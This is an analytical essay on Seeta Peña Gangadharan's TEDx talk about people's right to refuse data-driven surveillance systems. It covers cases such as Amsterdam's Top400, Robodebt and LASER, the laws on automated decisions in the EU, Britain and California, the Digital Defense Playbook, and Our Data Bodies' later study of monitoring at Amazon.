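Those with the most reason to refuse are often the least able to. This problem extends beyond the dependence on broadband and the resignation among Gangadharan's interviewees. In *Consent, coercion, colonialism*, Moore, Bloom and Nunes (2026) argue that people lose the right to refuse when they need to take part to survive. Refusing can mean exclusion even in less serious cases, such as the British leisure centres they mention, which turned away customers who would not enrol in facial recognition.

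People also can't refuse what they don't know about. From 2016 to 2019, Amsterdam used two data models to select more than 300 children and young adults for a crime prevention scheme, the Top400. One model selected 125 whom police had been in contact with but had not arrested or charged. In the chapter by Crooks and colleagues, Fieke Jansen recounts finding from official documents that the city advised officials not to mention the word "algorithm" if parents asked why their child was on the list. Some mothers feared that speaking publicly would bring more stigma or reprisals.

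Defenders of refusal reply that others can refuse on behalf of people at risk. James and colleagues describe Google employees who protested against military, immigration and policing contracts, and Swedish workers whose strikes stopped a plan to automate decisions about social benefits. These are good examples because an employer needs its workers in a way that a welfare office doesn't need its claimants. But James and colleagues acknowledge that they have "yet to find" widespread collective refusal in social welfare, and they favour refusal mainly for its potential.

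Refusal can also mean giving up something people want. New York's LinkNYC kiosks offered free, fast Wi-Fi to poorer neighbourhoods, and James and colleagues cite a critic who says the real aim was to make money from users' data. Even if that critic is right, someone who can't afford a connection might reasonably trade their data for one. Gangadharan agrees that access matters, and said at the Data & Society event that nobody could homeschool a child in the pandemic without reliable broadband. She would presumably want the Wi-Fi without the tracking, which is sensible but would mean improving the system rather than refusing it.

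The best case for fairness work and regulation is that they protect people who never object. A rule that made the Australian government prove each debt would have covered everybody who got a letter, including those too frightened or busy to fight it. Fairness researchers can find harms that no individual could see, because a person turned down for a loan doesn't know how the lender treated similar applicants. Archon Fung, a political scientist at Harvard who spoke at the same launch, wanted platforms to assign small teams to make their algorithms more truthful and civil. Fung bet, without offering evidence, that a team could improve a feed's "truth orientation" by 20 to 40 percent in about five weeks. Even an improvement of a few percent to a feed that billions of people read could do more good than thousands of people closing their accounts.

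The usual reply is that a fairer system can still serve a bad purpose. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin, whom James and colleagues quote, asks what it means to be "more accurately identifiable" in an unjust society. The reply is strong for LASER, because the police would still have kept their list under better rules, even though telling people they were on it and letting them appeal would have been a real gain. It is weaker for Robodebt, because most of the injustice lay in false debts and an unfair burden of proof, which accurate calculation and ordinary legal standards would have largely fixed.

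The choice between refusal and regulation is also less stark than Gangadharan makes it. *The Possibilities of Data Resistance in a Digital Society* (Beadle, 2024) uses acts of resistance to develop policy proposals, including a tax on data and public participation in regulating it. San Francisco combined refusal and regulation in the week of the talk when, after campaigners pressed for it, the city banned its own agencies from using facial recognition.

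A last worry is that institutions will borrow the language of refusal. James and colleagues imagine governments and companies dismissing complaints by saying that everyone could "just say no". At the launch, Gangadharan said she already sensed technology companies trying to co-opt the idea with offers of "participatory AI". She acknowledged that some people in the industry do good work, but thought such offers drew energy away from communities. Such offers can fairly be judged by whether participants can cancel the project.

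### Whether the law gives a right to refuse

As of late 2026, there is no general legal right to refuse data-driven systems, though some laws give individuals a narrow version of one. The best known is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

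The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many decisions. Analysts chose the people on the LASER lists, so a rule like Article 22 probably wouldn't have covered those lists, and the EU deals with police data in a separate directive. Britain, where Gangadharan gave the talk, loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant automated decisions as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene. The limits are tighter for sensitive data.

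California's rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules let people opt out when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or health care. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Some hiring and work allocation tools are also exempt from the opt-out if they work as intended and don't discriminate unlawfully. The rules cover only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so they don't let Angelenos opt out of police software or a housing authority's annual review.

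These rights could help someone like Jill if an employer's software rejected her without anyone reading her application, but probably not if a manager read the same background check and turned her down. An opt-out changes who makes the decision about one person, while Gangadharan wants people to be able to reject the terms of the whole system, together if necessary. James and colleagues similarly say that refusal may include demands for opt-out clauses but doesn't stop there.

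Rights that depend on consent are also easy to sign away. Jonathan Obar, another contributor to the chapter by Crooks and colleagues, describes two experiments with a fake social network called NameDrop. Of 543 undergraduates, 93 percent accepted terms requiring them to hand over their first-born child. Among 500 older adults, 83 percent agreed to give up a kidney or another organ.

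## How the talk reached people outside universities

The video was online by the end of June 2019, about six weeks after the talk. LSE's repository has held both the video and Gangadharan's prepared remarks since 12 July, according to her entry there. Their Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and share them with credit for non-commercial purposes, but not share altered versions. A teacher, for example, can hand out the whole talk but would need permission to publish an edited clip or a translation.

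Gangadharan's companion blog post first appeared on USAPP, LSE's blog about American politics and policy. The Media Policy Project blog and LSE Business Review then republished it, as did Inforrm, a blog about media law, on 30 June. The Inforrm version included an invitation to watch the talk, so some readers probably did. A European media freedom site also carried the headline and the editors' introduction, cut off mid-sentence, which suggests that an automatic feed posted it.

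The size of the talk's audience is unknown. The repository entry gives no download total, and a republished post shows only that people could have found the talk. The blogs that carried the post are mostly for people interested in politics, business or media law. Many of those readers work outside universities, but few are likely to be in Jill's or Mika's position.

Under the LSE Business Review version, a Year 12 school student wrote that they had "just listened to your TED Talk" and asked to interview Gangadharan for a major project. This is the clearest evidence that the talk led anyone to act, although it does not show anyone refusing a system.

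### What the blog post let her argue

In the talk, Gangadharan has a few minutes with a general audience, so she tells them about a woman who found her own arrest record and quotes four residents of the three cities. None of these people appears in the post, which instead covers history and an example of organised resistance.

Gangadharan's history centres on what she calls "a cruel irony". Before the 2008 financial crisis, subprime lenders used data to target neighbourhoods, and online marketers built innocuous-looking websites where people could work out what loans they might qualify for. The stimulus law that followed the crisis funded the broadband programme that she and others celebrated. That programme helped people get online just as targeting and manipulation were spreading from finance into hiring, housing, education and health care.

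Subprime marketing is a better example of control than the arrest record, because the lenders chose their targets and profited from them, while the search engine may only have returned a matching page. But the crisis had many causes besides data, and Gangadharan doesn't show that the later systems grew out of subprime marketing. Her more limited claim, that it "provided a clue" to what was coming, is fair.

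She also writes in the post that the same technology hurts some people more than others because people caught in a cycle of disadvantage have less support to help them recover. Somebody without savings may lose their electricity before they can dispute a mistaken bill that somebody with savings could pay and argue about later. Her example is the Coordinated Entry System for housing in Los Angeles.

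Her account of refusal also changes in the post. Gangadharan ends the talk by asking each listener, "What can you refuse?", and most of her earlier examples are things one person could do alone. The post, unlike the talk, gives some idea of what refusing together involves, by describing the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's long campaign against predictive policing. She discloses that the group was an early partner of Our Data Bodies and acknowledges that the campaign may look like "a high standard".

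Gangadharan is also more conciliatory towards other remedies in the post than in the talk. The post's title includes the reply "Sure, but" to proposals to break up big technology companies and make technology fairer, and she writes that these solutions "have limits". In the talk, she says that the experts' proposals make people forget their own power, and she mentions neither monopolies nor regulation. Someone who only watched the talk might well wonder why governments couldn't deal with the problem, which she at least addresses in the post.

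The post bases the right of refusal partly on dignity, while the talk bases it on choice. "People deserve to be treated as dignified human beings", she writes. An appeal to dignity would have suited Mika's story well, because having to prove every year that you are still poor is humiliating even if you pass and keep your home. An appeal to choice doesn't quite capture that.

### A more frightening summary

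People who find the talk in the repository first see a short summary, which refers to Gangadharan in the third person and may have been written to publicise the video. Its emphasis differs from that of her text. It opens with how little "most of us" realise about the digital systems that govern education, health and housing, and calls the secret use of data "even more terrifying". Her prepared remarks don't discuss education or health care, and her interviewees are well aware of such systems. Bebop and Mika can describe exactly what institutions know or want to know about them.

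The summary's last point is that being "a good digital citizen means rejecting technological systems that mistreat us". Gangadharan herself ends by saying that exercising the right of refusal will define what it means to be an "active" digital citizen. This small difference matters because people may decide not to use a right, while the summary makes refusal sound like a duty, which a tenant would fail by going along with the annual review to keep her home. Gangadharan comes close to the same idea, though, when she asks listeners what civil disobedience they are going to practise.

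### The Digital Defense Playbook

*Digital defense playbook* (Gangadharan, Petty and colleagues, 2018) was already another way for Our Data Bodies to reach the public. It is a workbook of group activities about data and surveillance, in English and Spanish. Its Creative Commons licence is looser than the talk's and lets people adapt the material if they give credit.

The four authors were Gangadharan, Tawana Petty, Tamika Lewis and Mariella Saba. According to Allied Media Projects, the Detroit organisation that sponsors the collective, the team had always planned a teaching tool, but its form became clear only after Lewis went to a conference in 2017. Lewis then compiled quick tips about data and algorithms, drawing on what interviewees and workshop participants had said in Charlotte. Later that year, Lewis, Petty and Gangadharan took drafts to another event and found that the material also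 appealed to engineers and teachers who rarely dealt with racial or economic justice.

The Playbook gives facilitators guidelines for running workshops, along with tip sheets, stories and pieces for reflection. The activities use everyday situations and practical analogies to start a discussion of how an institution collects data, shares it with other institutions, analyses it and uses it to make decisions. A group in Detroit could trace an unpaid water bill from the utility's records to the property tax account and then to the threat of foreclosure, and identify a different office to question at each step.

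Gangadharan's blog post reproduces a figure from the Playbook called "Mapping Your Data Self", which, judging by the title, is meant to chart the data that exists about you. Starting there makes sense because records about one person are usually held in many places, and nobody can correct or withhold a record without knowing who has it. A map would be less useful for finding what data brokers or police hold in secret. It also wouldn't make a landlord ignore an eviction, so the group still has to decide what to do next.

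Gangadharan and colleagues hoped the activities would help people see "the differences between being safe and being secure". For example, a camera on a street corner may make a building more secure while making some of the people who live there feel less safe. *Data Justice Stories* (2022), a collection of case studies, says the Playbook was intended for organisations and community members working for causes such as racial justice, immigrant rights and economic justice. Gangadharan spends part of the talk, by contrast, trying to persuade people who think surveillance isn't their problem.

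#### "Power not paranoia"

The Playbook's teaching is based on "Power Not Paranoia", a framework Saba developed in Los Angeles from conversations among the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, the Los Angeles Community Action Network and people in Skid Row. InterAccess, a Canadian arts organisation that profiled the collective, describes its aim as turning from paranoia towards community power. Learning how much others know about you can be demoralising, and someone who feels watched everywhere may withdraw. The workshops are meant to give people something to do about it, preferably with others.

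Gangadharan ends her list of the ways interviewees refuse by saying that they are "building power not paranoia". She doesn't explain the phrase, credit Saba or mention the Playbook, so listeners had no way of knowing that the phrase was connected to a method and a free workbook. The phrase also makes her claim about the interviewees a little harder to assess, because it was the organisers' slogan before she used it to describe what residents were doing. Some residents might have described their own behaviour more modestly.

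#### Who has used it

The best evidence that people used the Playbook comes from Detroit. Detroit Community Technology Project's *Data Justice* page, from about 2020, lists Playbook trainings among the group's current work. But the director of that programme belonged to Our Data Bodies, so the authors were partly using their own material.

Other organisations also refer to the Playbook. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, includes it among the sources for its activities. The reading list in LA County Arts' *Intro to Data Justice Workshop* (2025) includes it and two other publications by the collective, but not the talk. An online collection of teaching materials on data ethics includes Gangadharan and colleagues' workbook, but describes it as a curriculum on "consentful" technology. That sounds more like a separate curriculum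 that the Detroit group was helping to write, so whoever made the entry may not have looked at the Playbook closely.

The Playbook clearly reached people outside its workshops, and it had a modest practical effect on the Turing Institute's activities. It is unknown whether people who attended a workshop later refused anything. None of this is evidence of the talk's influence, because the Playbook came out first and people could find it without having heard of TEDxLondon.

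### Our Data Bodies after the talk

The collective later studied work at Amazon. For *Tracked & Targeted*, Gangadharan, Arberry and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 current and former workers, including warehouse staff, drivers and managers. They did the research with United for Respect, which organises workers, and Athena, a coalition of worker centres. Saba, who had helped write the Playbook, was also on the research team.

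Amazon's warehouse scanners record how fast people work, and a system called ADAPT can issue automated warnings to those who fall behind. Workers told the researchers they struggled to see the data or camera footage that managers used against them. Some started collecting their own data to dispute decisions. This is an example of refusal in Gangadharan's sense, because these workers stayed in the job but would not accept the company's account of what they had done.

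Refusal was apparently not the usual response. The researchers write that workers "refuse to accept" dehumanising management, but they also found that "many more find it easier to quit or be fired" than to fight a decision. Even quitting, seemingly the strongest refusal available to an employee, did not always free workers from the monitoring, because Amazon made it easy to be rehired and people who needed the wages came back. The interviewees had typically gone out of their way to talk to researchers, so they may have been more defiant than their colleagues. If so, refusal was even less common than the interviews suggest.

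The Economic Security Project, an organisation that works on economic policy, brought the findings to another audience in January 2024 with *Tracked and Targeted*. The researchers had called their report interim and said it marked "just the beginning".

Our Data Bodies still exists, but it is hard to tell how much it is doing. Allied Media Projects lists it as a sponsored project and asks for donations on *Our Data Bodies (ODB)*, a page with a 2026 copyright date. InterAccess, in a project that ran from 2023 to 2025, described the collective as four people in the United States, Britain and South Africa who had begun building coalitions in South Africa. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, marked the collective "Active" in November 2024 but still described it as a team of five in the original three cities. The Amazon study is much better evidence of activity than these listings.

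### From residents to technology workers

In the abstract for her April 2021 talk at the University of Washington iSchool, Gangadharan extended the idea of refusal from people on the receiving end of technology to the people who build it. Her main example was Google employees' opposition to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. She refers to walkouts over Maven, but the best-known protests against it were a petition and some resignations. The mass walkout at Google in November 2018 was about sexual harassment.

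Technology workers are in some ways better placed to refuse than anyone in the 2019 talk. A company can't easily finish a project if its engineers won't work on it, and many engineers could find another job. But they may object for different reasons than the people the system affects, and they can stop objecting once their own concerns are met.

The abstract also counts "public interest technology" and other ethical frameworks as implicit forms of rejection, which makes refusal a very broad category. This is quite a change from the TEDx talk, where Gangadharan treated kinder companies and more diverse technologists as distractions. She may have come to think that some people who try to reform technology from the inside share the frustration of those who refuse it.

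The 2021 talk shows how Gangadharan's thinking developed, and its audience was mainly academic. There is no clear evidence that journalists, teachers or campaigners used the TEDx talk itself. Scholars who write about refusal can draw on her longer work. James and colleagues, for instance, cite her 2020 chapter on digital exclusion, which includes the theory and references that a short talk leaves out.
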